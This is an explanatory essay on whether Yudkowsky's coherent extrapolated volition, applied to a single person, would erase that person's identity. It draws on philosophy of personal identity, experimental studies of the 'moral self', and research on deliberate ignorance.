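# Can coherent extrapolated volition be applied to one person without erasing that person's identity?

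## What is personal coherent extrapolated volition?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what people should build a very powerful artificial intelligence to do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought better and were closer to the people they wish to be, and then act on that. It would do this instead of obeying people's actual requests or following a list of moral rules from its programmers. Personal CEV applies the same idea to a single person. According to the CEV entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum, people often use "CEV" to mean what an idealised version of one person would want, apart from any plan to build an AI.

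### Decision and volition

Yudkowsky explains volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. Someone who gives Fred box A just because he asked for it has not really helped him.

Yudkowsky lists four ways to say what went wrong. Fred would be disappointed on opening the box. He would look back and wish he had chosen differently. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and box A was only his guess at it. And if he had known where the diamond was, he would have picked box B. All four favor box B, so nobody has to choose between them. They agree partly because the case is so easy. Fred already wants the diamond, and learning where it is leaves him otherwise unchanged. But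 if enough about a person changes, what she would choose or regret afterwards may depend on desires she doesn't have yet.

In Yudkowsky's harder case, Fred is now a hunter-gatherer from the fictional "Islets of Langerhans", and someone wants to know what code his volition would choose for a benevolent AI. To write it, Fred would need years of education, new skills and answers to moral questions that he can't yet pose. Different possible future Freds would write different code. Yudkowsky leaves open whether today's Fred would recognise any of them, given how many of the Islets' beliefs they would have rejected. But he thinks the present Fred has relevant wishes. For example, Fred wouldn't want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he has never heard of a solar system.

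Extrapolation is the step from Fred to his volition. It starts from a model of Fred's mind, adds what the AI knows about the world, and yields what he would want after specified changes. Yudkowsky admits that calling a process extrapolation guarantees nothing about it, since the name could be given to one that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. He wants the AI to approximate, roughly, the result of putting new knowledge into someone's head, having her think for a year, and seeing what her opinion is after fifty more years of growing up.

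### The clauses of the formula

Yudkowsky's 2004 formula, which he calls poetic, begins with "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and adds further conditions. He wrote it in the plural, and each clause works differently when applied to one person.

"Knew more" corrects her false beliefs and fills gaps in her knowledge. This clause changes Fred's choice from box A to box B. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you expect that she would ask for it if she could see what you see. The added knowledge would change her belief about the means but not her aim.

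"Thought faster" means giving a person more time to reason. In Yudkowsky's example, someone plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought would prefer a simpler method using three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also uses the phrase to include thinking smarter, with more neurons or more computing power. Arbital's version emphasises hearing more arguments. Its example is a person who wants revenge on the Capulet family, but would lose the desire itself after a long discussion of what revenge does to civilisations.

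"Were more the people we wished we were" brings in second-order desires, or desires about one's own desires. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts other people, but he actually hates Steve and has made up that reason. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to grow into a "celestial being of pure energy" who hates nobody. An extrapolated Fred with less hatred would be horrified at his earlier self, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The clause therefore uses some of a person's desires to decide which of her others count. But leaving out the murder depends on Yudkowsky's assumption that Fred's wish to be free of hatred keeps growing even after he learns that celestial beings are a myth. If Fred had lost that wish when he stopped believing the myth, much less in him would have opposed the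 hatred.

The phrase "had grown up farther together" brings other people into the extrapolation. Yudkowsky doesn't want to extrapolate the person you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell, so the model has to include years of conversation, example and influence. This is natural enough for humanity as a whole but awkward for one person, because somebody has to choose her company in the extrapolation, and that choice may change who she becomes. Arbital's account of the individual case lists only three directions of change: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more reflectivity, meaning self-knowledge and to some degree self-control. It acknowledges that more self-control raises the question of which parts of a self ought to control the others.

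"Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means that the person's wishes also apply to the extrapolation itself. Her volition should reflect only the desires and aspects of her personality that she would want it to reflect. In Fred's case, the AI must determine whether he wants a given desire included before it works out what his volition recommends. This could exclude a craving that a person disowns, but it is much less clear whether it could also protect a belief that she cherishes.

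Where the extrapolation diverges, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. The phrase "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" in the formula lets the procedure rewrite or replace itself.

### Distance, spread and muddle

Yudkowsky uses three measures to describe how trustworthy an extrapolation is. He calls them ad hoc, and none has a scale.

Distance, measured from the person's actual decision, is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to her as she is now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation, as Fred would about box B. At medium distance, she would need long education and argument before the wish seemed obvious in retrospect. Yudkowsky puts Fred's not wanting to kill Steve here. At long distance, she would find the wish incomprehensible, which is different from finding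 it outrageous.

Spread is unpredictability. You might predictably want a banana tomorrow, predictably not want one, or have a 30% chance of wanting one that depends on things nobody can compute. The wish to be a better person can increase or reduce spread. It increases spread when someone hasn't decided what kind of person to become, because that uncertainty affects hundreds of later choices. It reduces spread when someone is torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City but would predictably move to Australia if she were nicer.

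Muddle is self-contradiction, as when she wouldn't want the banana if she were given it but would complain if she were denied it. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet he would be indignant to find box A empty. His indignation makes this a muddle, because without it he would simply be content not to know.

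These measures were meant to limit what the AI does. Distance and spread should weaken a recommendation to do something much faster than they weaken a warning against it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that unimaginably distant future selves will prize cheesecake, for reasons no one can now grasp. That would be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake but a decent reason to stop people from destroying it. Yudkowsky had second thoughts before finishing the essay and made these rules optional features of the starting procedure.

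### From humanity to one person

In the 2004 text, "coherent" describes strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, when those volitions are neither muddled nor spread and no strong disagreement counters them. This is not a majority vote, since a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60%.

Personal CEV involves only one person, so "coherent" has to mean that her own desires are consistent with each other, not that different people agree. A remark by Yudkowsky, quoted on LessWrong, partly supports this reading. He meant that an AI running on a single extrapolated human should act only on the coherent parts of that person's extrapolated volition, and should keep acceptable options open where the extrapolation could have more than one outcome. He did not mean to promise that anyone's extrapolated volition will be coherent.

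Arbital's example of an incoherent person is someone who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent ranking fits those choices, which limits what an AI can do on her behalf, but it could still help her in several sensible ways. It could offer all three toppings at once and see what she takes, or work out which she would enjoy most. It could let her pick her own toppings and only make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. It could also work out what she would ask for after learning that her preferences are circular. Within one person, low muddle (little self-contradiction) and low spread (little unpredictability in what she would want) largely take the place of coherence between people.

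Yudkowsky considered starting with a separate extrapolation for each individual, but decided against it. The programmers would have to write the rules for how individual volitions interact and who counts as an individual. No separate volition could rewrite those rules, so the programmers' mistakes would be permanent. A collective procedure can choose to hand over to an individual one, but not the reverse. He calls this a "one-way hatch", and says that if it opened the other way he would start with individuals. Individual volition seems perfectly sensible to him as a later arrangement.

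This argument is about who should initially hold power over a shared world. It gives no reason to think that one person's extrapolated volition is ill-defined or not worth knowing. Yudkowsky raises another worry that applies more directly to a single person, which is that how a mind develops can depend heavily on things that were never in it. A six-month-old's mind contains no plan for becoming an adult human; genes and parents supply that. If the infant's volition were extrapolated only from what is in the infant's mind, the result might be a strange "super-infant" that never became a human being in the ordinary sense.

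Finding the volition of humanity may also depend on personal CEV. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) point out that it might require at least partly finding the volitions of individuals, so problems with personal CEV would affect the larger project too. Yudkowsky's own description, which includes a detailed model of each mind, suggests the same. A 2010 variant by Tarleton, which they cite, makes the dependence explicit by extrapolating every person completely and then having the extrapolated people negotiate. But the dependence isn't certain. Yudkowsky also thought that an AI could perhaps predict a population better than it could predict any one member, and be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something. That wouldn't require getting any particular person right.

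Muehlhauser and Williamson also separate idealisation from extrapolation. An idealised self has certain ideal features, such as infinite speed of thought, and it doesn't matter how one arrives at the description. An extrapolated self is what the actual person would be like after certain changes or experiences, and she needn't be ideal. CEV uses extrapolation, which is at least a better starting point for addressing the worry about identity, because there is a path from the person to her extrapolated self and one can ask what happened to her along the way.

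### The philosophical ancestry

The idea is much older than the AI proposal. Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics* (1874), considered the view that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw, and fully realised in imagination, the consequences of every course open to him. The view refers to what he would desire now because, as Sidgwick had noticed, some conduct alters what people are apt to desire, so a man might live out the life of "a contented pig" and never regret it. John Rawls, in 1971, identified a person's good with the plan she would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts, including what it would be like to carry the plan out. Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, held that people's rational wants are those they would have with all the relevant information, the greatest care in reasoning and a state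 of mind suited to rational choice. Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines a fully informed and instrumentally flawless version of a person, A, and calls this version A+. He asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's place, not what A+ wants for himself, since their needs differ: A+ has no use for more information, for example. Railton's traveller Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, and would want him to want clear fluids. Rosati (1995) named this family of views "Ideal Advisor" theories.

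Philosophers have raised serious objections to those theories, and Muehlhauser and Williamson ask whether personal CEV inherits them. They think the two differ in purpose. An ideal advisor theory defines what it is for something to be good for a person, so it has to give a plausible answer in every case. Personal CEV is a technique an AI could use to estimate what a person values, and an estimate can be good enough even if it is sometimes wrong.

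The distinction is useful but only partly reassuring. An estimate can tolerate occasional errors, but a method that gets the same people's values wrong every time, because it removes the beliefs those values rest on, is a bad way to estimate them. CEV's supporters do not always treat it as only an estimate. Arbital's article also describes a theory of what moral words mean that identifies "rightness", for a given speaker at a given time, with the extrapolated volition of that speaker's brain. If that theory is correct, the extrapolated volition is what is right for that speaker rather than an estimate of it, and an AI that computes it correctly has nothing further to get right.

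A comment under Muehlhauser and Williamson's article sketches how the estimate might work. A man is about to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, and an accurate model of him predicts that he will drink it. Suppose the model can be split into his final desires, the things he wants for their own sake, and his beliefs about the world. If the AI's beliefs then replace his, the model predicts that he will ask for water. The method depends on separating desires from beliefs, which is easy in this example.

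The case for extrapolation is much harder to make for someone like the obscurantist, who is proud of not knowing certain things and opposes learning them, because the ignorance that extrapolation would remove is part of who she is. It is unclear whether a procedure based on what she would want after such a change would still serve her. If it would not, that could be a reason to give up extrapolation, or it could be a loss worth accepting.

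## What would count as losing one's identity?

Suppose an AI works out that the obscurantist, if she learned the things she refuses to learn, would be glad she had and would want everyone in her village to learn them too. Someone who complains that this extrapolation erases her could mean that she would cease to exist, so the AI is consulting someone else's wishes. They could mean that she would still exist, but with a different character. Or they could mean that she stays exactly as she is, but what she cares about no longer affects what happens.

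Each of these can occur without the others. Someone who dies and leaves a will has ceased to exist, but her executors still carry out her wishes. A man who joins a strict religious order at forty may keep hardly any of his old character, but he is still the man named on his birth certificate. A prisoner whose guards ignore all his requests still exists and has the same character. A reply to one version of the charge may therefore leave the others unanswered.

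### Ceasing to exist

Whether someone has ceased to exist is a question about numerical identity, which has little to do with resemblance. Identical twins are two people however alike they are, and a woman of eighty is the same person she was at eight, though she hardly resembles the girl she was then.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005), the most popular account of what makes someone the same person over time was, until quite recently, a psychological one descended from John Locke. On the usual reading of Locke, a later person is the same as an earlier one if she remembers the earlier person's thoughts and experiences. Thomas Reid objected with the case of a boy who steals apples, becomes a brave officer and ends up as a retired general. The officer remembers the theft and the general remembers being the officer, but the general has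 forgotten the theft. Locke's account then implies that the general is the same person as the boy, because both are the same person as the officer, and also that he is not, because he doesn't remember being the boy.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) avoids this by using two relations. Psychological connectedness consists of direct connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a belief, desire or character trait. It comes in degrees. Parfit counts it as strong when the number of direct connections over any given day is at least half the number that hold from day to day in the lives of nearly all actual people. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so the general is continuous with the boy even if few direct connections between them remain. On the psychological criterion, a later person is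 the same as an earlier one if she alone is psychologically continuous with the earlier one.

By this standard, learning some unwelcome facts would not end the obscurantist's existence. If she read an encyclopedia next year, she would keep her memories, her language, her friends and most of her plans. Her pride in not knowing would be one broken connection among thousands. A defender of the charge could reply that distinctive connections should count for more, since a simple count gives a lifelong conviction the same weight as the memory of a bus timetable. But that reply changes the question from whether she still exists to who she is. The threshold also applies to the amount of change per day, so a slow transformation can meet it when a sudden one with the same result would not.

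The main rival is the biological view, on which each of us is a human animal and persists as long as the animal does. On this view the obscurantist's identity is even more secure, because she keeps the same body however much she reads. A model of her running inside a computer is not an animal, so it couldn't be her, but it describes a later stage of the same animal. The difficulty for this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that most people think you would go with your cerebrum if surgeons transplanted it into another body.

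Bernard Williams's 1970 paper *The Self and the Future* describes a case in which someone tells you that you will be tortured tomorrow, but that he will first remove your memories and give you another person's character and past. Most of us would still fear the pain. If that fear makes sense, then at least part of how we think about ourselves allows a person to survive the loss of her whole psychology. Parfit drew a more radical conclusion from puzzles of this kind, that identity is not what matters in survival.

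Williams's case is hard, but it involves far more damage to a person than correcting their beliefs would. Of the things personal CEV might destroy, numerical identity is the least plausible, at least when the extrapolation is modest.

### Surviving as someone different

The charge could also mean that a person loses ideals he considers essential to himself, as in Parfit's example of a nineteenth-century Russian nobleman. The young man is a socialist who will inherit large estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he tells her. If he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist and to see her husband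 as a corrupted later self.

In middle age he does ask. Parfit suggests that the wife might plausibly think she is still bound and that giving in would betray the young man she married, as though she had obligations to two different people. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, stresses that Parfit doesn't claim the young man and the older man are numerically different people, though many philosophers have used the case as evidence for that view. The older man presumably remembers making the arrangement, and he is still her husband, but he has lost what the young man thought made him who he was.

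In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), Marya Schechtman separates the question of reidentification, which asks whether this is the same person as that one, from the question of characterisation, which asks what beliefs, values, desires, actions and experiences make someone the person she is. An amnesiac who asks "Who am I?" wants an answer to the first question, while an adolescent in an identity crisis knows his name and address and wants an answer to the second. On Schechtman's account, people make traits and experiences their own by fitting them into a life story, mostly without putting it into words, and some traits belong to a person more fully than others.

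She adds that the story must broadly fit the facts. A man who believes he is Napoleon doesn't acquire Napoleon's identity by telling himself Napoleon's story. So when someone's identity depends on false beliefs, extrapolation might seem to remove only what was never a sound part of that person. This argument works less well against the obscurantist, who makes no mistake about her own life. She knows that there are things she doesn't know, and her story is about refusing to learn them.

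Harry Frankfurt locates a person's identity in her will rather than her life story, and particularly in what she cannot help caring about. He gives the example of a mother who concludes after careful thought that she should give up her child for adoption, then finds that she can't go through with it. She still accepts the arguments for adoption, but she doesn't wish she could act on them. Frankfurt calls this volitional necessity. It differs from an addict's craving because the mother wholeheartedly endorses the care that stops her, and for Frankfurt such limits define the shape of a person's will. He says that after Agamemnon is forced to betray either his daughter or his army, there is a sense in which the man he had been no longer exists.

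On Frankfurt's view, the obscurantist's pride is a habit if she would pick up the encyclopedia on a dull afternoon. But if she could no more open it than the mother could hand over the child, an extrapolated self who opens it happily has a will with different limits. Her inability to open it would show that the attitude is central to her, but not that it is good, since a fanatic may also be unable to stop caring about his cause.

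Williams explains why the loss would matter to the person herself. Some of our desires, like the desire for a comfortable chair, depend on our being alive. Others, which he calls categorical desires, don't depend on this and give us a reason to go on living. *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976) describes "ground projects", the commitments that propel someone into the future and give her life much of its meaning. His earlier essay on the Makropulos case, about a woman who has lived for more than three hundred years, argues that someone can sensibly hope for a future only if she will be the one living it and that life is suitably related to the aims she now has in wanting to survive. An extrapolation can meet the first condition but not the second. The obscurantist might agree that the well-read woman would be her, and still see nothing in that woman's life that she has reason to look forward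 to.

These accounts differ on what makes up a character, but they all imply that a person can change in some ways without losing their self. For example, a preference for tea over coffee is seldom a ground project, and few people would find giving it up unthinkable.

### Losing all influence

Most descriptions of personal CEV don't require the AI to change the person. The AI acts on a prediction about her, and she may stay the same. The only thing she may lose is influence. For example, the AI could stock a village library because an obscurantist's better-informed self would ask for it, while leaving the obscurantist herself as ignorant as before.

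The nobleman's arrangement guards against this. He can't make sure that he will stay a socialist, but the document and the promise can make sure that the land is still handled according to his socialist ideals. If he abandons those ideals and his wife keeps her word, he will have lost his character but kept his influence, which is the reverse of what happened to the obscurantist in the village.

A person can lose some influence over the result without having grounds to complain about the AI. When it gives Fred box B, his mistaken belief about the diamond no longer affects the result, and he is glad. He would have grounds to complain if the AI disregarded one of his final desires. The obscurantist is a harder case because her ignorance looks like missing information that extrapolation should supply, but she values it for its own sake.

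If the AI consults only an extrapolated self who has dropped the attitude, the present woman's wish never enters the calculation. One could object that being disregarded is not a way of losing one's identity, since people lose elections without being erased, but a losing voter's wishes are still counted. And because personal CEV produces a recommendation, influence over that recommendation is the main thing she stands to gain or lose from it.

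### Which changes people notice in others

Psychologists have tested which changes make people say that someone is no longer the same person. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five studies with American participants. In one, 148 people read versions of a story in which Jim has a partial brain transplant after an accident. They rated the statement that the recipient is still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when he woke up mentally unchanged, 2.7 when he could not recognise objects, 3.7 when he had no memories of his life, 3.7 when he had no desires, and 4.8 when he had no moral conscience, which was the only average above the neutral midpoint of 4.

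In another study, 209 people imagined pills that each removed a single trait and rated how much the person would change, from 0% to 100%. Moral traits received the highest ratings. Molouki and Bartels (2017), in *Personal change and the continuity of the self*, later asked 292 participants to imagine changes to forty of their own characteristics and rate each change from 0 ("really be myself") to 100 ("not at all be myself"). The scales measure different things, but the traits fall in much the same order in both studies.

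| What changes | Change in another person, 0–100 (Strohminger and Nichols) | Change in oneself, direction unspecified, 0–100 (Molouki and Bartels) |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 60.7 | 63.1 |
| Personality | 51.8 | 48.4 |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4 | 37.1 |
| Memories | 39.2 | 26.2 |

Strohminger and Nichols also ran two studies about the soul. When 318 people imagined Jim's soul moving into a new body, they expected his moral traits to move with it more than his memories or tastes. Another 118 people chose which of two traits would survive reincarnation. They chose honesty in 89% of its pairings and creativity, the most frequently chosen nonmoral trait, in 46.6%.

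The last study bears most directly on knowing more. In it, 79 people imagined meeting an old friend again after forty years and rated how much each change in him would alter his "true self". Learning French scored 32.1 and knowing the meaning of more words scored 34.3, while becoming racist scored 74.1 and becoming spiritual 64.0. So participants saw little threat in acquired knowledge. If they would see extrapolation as a threat to the self, it is probably because the knowledge could change someone's values or faith.

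These results fit awkwardly with a charge about distinctive attitudes. Strohminger and Nichols conclude that highly distinctive features, such as traumatic memories or a hatred of broccoli, count for less than near-universal ones such as the capacity for empathy. Their own figures support this less clearly, since in the pill study losing traumatic memories scored 65.5% and losing empathy 64.3%. The design may also matter, because *The Aesthetic Self* describes experiments in which each participant judged one vividly imagined change rather than a long list, and taste in music and art played a role similar to that of moral traits. In any case, whether the obscurantist has lost what sets her apart is a different question from whether she is still recognizably herself. A person could keep her honesty and kindness, and so count as the same woman to most of her neighbors, while losing everything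 that made her different from them.

### When the change is an improvement

Supporters of personal CEV can point out that extrapolation is supposed to make the person better informed and closer to who she wishes to be. The experiments do suggest that improvement disturbs people's sense of identity less than other changes do.

Tobia based his study on Phineas Gage, the railroad worker whose friends said he was "no longer Gage" after an iron rod went through his skull in 1848 and left him, by their account, a worse man. Tobia gave 140 people one of two stories, in which a kind Phineas becomes cruel or a cruel Phineas becomes kind. Participants then used a scale from 1 to 7 to side with Art (1), who thinks Phineas is the same person but has changed, or Bart (7), who thinks the original Phineas is gone and a different person now exists. The average was 3.26 when Phineas got worse and 2.61 when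 he got better.

A second experiment, also with 140 people, used the Russian nobleman. Some participants read Parfit's version, and others read one in which the young man opposes socialism and wants to keep the land from the peasants, but later comes to favor giving it away. In both versions, the young man says that his ideals are essential to him and that a self without them would be corrupted. But participants were readier to see the generous old landowner as the same man, free to release his wife from her promise (the averages were 3.63 for the original and 2.85 for the reversed story). Whether the change seemed good mattered more than what he had called essential to himself.

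In 2014 Newman, Bloom and Knobe found that people see morally good changes in others as expressing the "true self", and that liberals and conservatives differ about which changes those are. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the 2014 studies with 803 Americans and confirmed both findings. The political effect was far larger than in the original, with a partial eta squared (roughly, how much of the variation in answers an effect accounts for) of 0.35 against 0.04. An AI's designers who think knowledge is good for people would therefore be inclined to see the educated obscurantist as her true self, while friends who shared her outlook would be inclined to think she had been corrupted, so neither impression is independent evidence about what has happened to her.

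The studies by Molouki and Bartels avoid part of this problem, because their participants judged changes to themselves. On a scale where higher scores meant being less oneself, improvement averaged 27.0 and worsening averaged 50.4. In a study of 299 people, the worsening of a trait scored about 40 if they had expected it and 72 if they had expected the trait to stay the same. Another study, of 399 people, found a similar effect of expectations.

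Another 310 people chose traits they wanted to improve and traits they wanted to keep as they were. If a trait they hoped to improve did improve, the score was 14.7, but if it stayed the same, the score was 32.8. Failing to become who you want to be can apparently feel like being less yourself. The pattern held in a further study of 361 people, and it is encouraging for the clause about being "more the people we wished we were". For someone like Fred, who hopes to outgrow his hatred, an extrapolated self without hatred may feel more like him than an unchanged one.

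That study is bad news for the obscurantist, though. Its highest average, 74.3, came when people imagined the worsening of a trait they wanted to keep. If she regards learning as a kind of spoiling, this is the closest match to her case, even if others would describe the change differently. The match isn't exact, because the experimenters gave participants traits such as their intelligence or values and assumed that hardly anyone would want a trait to get worse.

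How someone describes the change may also decide whether she accepts it. *Preferences for psychological enhancements* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of young, healthy people's willingness to take drugs that would enhance their own traits. People were much more reluctant to enhance traits they saw as fundamental to who they are, such as social comfort, than traits like the ability to concentrate. But when an advertising line presented the drug as enabling the fundamental self rather than enhancing it, interest rose and the difference between the two kinds of trait disappeared. The drug was supposed to do the same thing either way. So if someone described an extrapolation to the obscurantist as becoming who she really is, she might agree to it as much because of the description as because of the change.

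### Similarity or sameness?

In 2018, Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argued that the psychologists doing this research had confused being similar with being the same individual. A woman who says that her brother has been a different person since his divorce still believes that he is her brother. On this view, participants who say that Jim without a conscience isn't really Jim are reporting how much he has changed, so their answers are not evidence about numerical identity.

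Several of the studies do seem to measure how much a person has changed, not whether he still exists. Participants in the pill experiment rated how much someone had changed, and they could give a high rating while being completely confident that he still existed. Molouki and Bartels say that they measure degrees of continuity, and they avoid calling this "identity".

Tobia's experiments are harder to explain away as judgements about similarity. Bart holds that one person died and another exists, which is hard to read as a claim about resemblance. Similarity also can't easily explain why participants responded differently to the two stories about Phineas, because going from kind to cruel is as large a change as going from cruel to kind. Urminsky and Bartels also argue that the number of features two selves share is a poor guide to people's judgements, and they propose "personal continuity"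 as a third notion besides numerical identity and similarity. Still, all four of Tobia's averages fall on Art's side of the midpoint, so the typical participant leaned towards thinking that Phineas and the nobleman were still there, even after the changes for the worse.

Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, repeated the work of Strohminger and Nichols. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as successful. This gives more reason to trust that people answer in this way, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity about which question they thought they were answering.

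Earp, Lewis and colleagues (2022) note in *Experimental Philosophical Bioethics of Personal Identity* that the participants in this research have overwhelmingly been "WEIRD" (from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies) and that many of the stories involve brain transplants, magic pills or reincarnation. But the importance of moral character is not just a product of strange stories. They also describe a more realistic study from 2015, in which Strohminger and Nichols turned to the relatives of people with neurodegenerative diseases. Families dealing with frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behavior, saw the patient as more of a different person than did families dealing with Alzheimer's disease or a disease of movement.

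Even perfect data of this kind would leave the philosophical question open, as Tobia explains with a dilemma about his own result. If the direction of a change has no bearing on whether someone is the same person, then people's intuitions about Gage and the nobleman are responding to something irrelevant, and philosophers shouldn't rely on them. If direction is part of what identity consists in, then somebody has to explain why the corrupted nobleman still seems to be married to the same wife. A survey also couldn't settle whether the wife may break her promise, because that depends on what she owes to the young man and to the older one.

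The experiments support the narrower claim that people accept a great deal of change in themselves and others if they welcome its direction. A large change therefore does not by itself mean that someone has lost their identity. The hard cases for personal CEV are those in which the person would not welcome the direction of the change.

Anyone who defends personal CEV has to say which kind of loss it prevents. A defender who claims that the obscurantist would still exist need only find the right sort of continuity between her and the well-read woman. One who claims that her character would survive must find in that woman the projects and cares that the obscurantist could not give up without, in Frankfurt's sense, ceasing to be who she was. One who claims that she keeps some influence must name something the AI would do differently because of what she cares about now, including things her extrapolated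 self no longer cares about.

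## How can extrapolation remove what makes a person distinctive?

The obscurantist comes from *Extrapolating an Obscurantist's Volition*, a short post on LessWrong. The poster thought that extrapolating her desires would leave "probably not much, if anything at all" of her identity, but at first gave no argument for this. When a commenter asked for one, the poster answered that CEV might draw on the very facts she refuses to learn, although not knowing them is a core part of who she is. Written out in steps, the argument is:

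1. The obscurantist is who she is partly because there are things she doesn't know and refuses to learn.
2. Personal CEV works out what she would want if she knew more, and "more" may include those things.
3. Someone who has learned them no longer has the ignorance, and may no longer have the refusal.
4. So the extrapolated self lacks part of what made the obscurantist who she is, and if that part was most of what set her apart, little of her is left.

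Step 3 is only partly certain. She can't learn something and remain ignorant of it, but she might keep her refusal and her pride. One commenter compared her to a mercenary who is unhappy when his money is taken away but is still a mercenary. Likewise, an obscurantist who has learned too much may be an unhappy obscurantist. The poster replied that the whole point of CEV is to satisfy desires, so a procedure that leaves her unhappy has failed. That complaint is fair, but it is about whether she is satisfied, not whether she is still an obscurantist. She can only be unhappy about knowing if she still wishes she didn't know, so the poster concedes that the obscurantist has survived.

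The argument therefore works only when learning the facts would also end the person's wish not to have learned them. A woman who refuses to read about evolution because her preacher told her it makes people cruel may drop her objection when she finds out that it doesn't. Another woman may refuse because she loves living in a world with some mystery in it, and she could learn the whole theory and still miss the mystery for the rest of her life.

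The poster didn't think that the case forces anyone to give up personal CEV, and offered it as a complication to keep in mind. (Some commenters thought that her own wishes would block the extrapolation before it began, which is a separate question.)

### Four desires about not knowing

The post also points out that "I don't want to know" can express several different desires. Suppose a widow has a locked box of her husband's letters that would show whether he was faithful to her.

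She may simply have no desire to find out. In that case extrapolation does little harm, because it doesn't frustrate any desire. The poster accepted this in the comments, since an AI could use the knowledge without telling her.

The widow may instead not want to know what the letters say, and may be upset if a cousin told her. An AI can respect this wish by keeping quiet. But the extrapolated widow has read the letters. If they relieved her, she may want the real widow to hear the good news, and an AI that follows her advice will then override the real widow's continuing wish not to know.

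Or the widow may have no desire to act as if she knew what the letters say. For example, she has no wish to remove from her will a friend of her husband's whom the letters might mention. Again, she lacks a desire, so there is none for extrapolation to frustrate, but extrapolation could add one. The extrapolated widow may badly want that friend out of the will.

Finally, she may want to act as if she did not know. Whatever the letters contain, she wants to go on tending her husband's grave and speaking well of him. The poster singled out this desire as the most problematic for CEV. An AI that acts on the extrapolated widow's wishes is acting on the contents of the box, whether or not it tells her about them. If it lets the grave go to ruin because the better-informed widow would no longer care about it, the real widow has lost something she wanted, even if she never learns why.

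Yet this desire is also the one most likely to survive knowledge. A person who learns a secret can no longer satisfy her wish not to know it, but she can still carry on as before. Courts rely on people doing this when a judge tells jurors to disregard something they have just heard. The jurors may agree that they should, and learning more about the defendant need not change their minds. Similarly, an extrapolated widow who knows every word of the letters could still want the AI to act as though the box were shut, depending on why the real widow wanted it to.

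### How unusual is the obscurantist?

The poster called the example "admittedly contrived", though one commenter claimed to have met several such people. But wanting not to know particular things is very common. Psychologists call it deliberate ignorance when someone chooses not to know the answer to a question that matters to her, even though the answer is free. In *Cassandra's Regret* (2017), Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero report interviews in which representative samples of 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain said whether they would want the answers to ten questions.

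| Question | Germans who would not want to know |
|---|---|
| What will your partner die of? | 90.4% |
| When will your partner die? | 89.5% |
| When will you die? | 87.7% |
| What will you die of? | 87.3% |
| Will your new marriage end in divorce? | 86.5% |
| How did the football match you recorded end? | 76.9% |
| What are you getting for Christmas? | 59.6% |
| Is there life after death? | 56.9% |
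| Is the sapphire you bought on vacation genuine? | 48.6% |
| What sex is your unborn child? | 40.3% |

The Spanish figures averaged only 1.5 percentage points lower. In the German sample, 1.1% of people wanted all the answers, compared with 0.6% in the Spanish sample.

These percentages are weak evidence of how often people prefer ignorance in general. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero chose questions that seemed likely to put people off, and left out things nearly everyone would want to know, such as next week's lottery numbers. The sapphire test cost 50 euros, so some people may have declined it to save money. Most of the questions were also hypothetical, and fewer people refuse when they can have a real test. According to the paper, about 10% of Canadian adults with a family history of Huntington's disease chose not to take a predictive test, and about 20% of Malawian adults at risk of HIV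 chose not to learn their results, even when offered money. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had his genome sequenced on the condition that he not be told whether he carried a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease.

The same survey included questions about paternity, which gave similar results. The two psychologists returned to that subject in *Uncertainty about paternity* (2024). A man can now easily find out from a DNA test whether he is his child's biological father, so a man who remains uncertain may well have chosen to.

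Few of these people prefer ignorance in general, though. If that preference were a general trait, someone who turned down one answer would tend to turn down the others. Among Germans, the answers to the two questions about one's own death had a correlation of 0.83. But the average correlation among the five more pleasant questions was only 0.14, so someone who doesn't want to hear the football score is hardly more likely than anyone else to leave the sapphire untested. These look more like separate preferences than a trait central to someone's identity.

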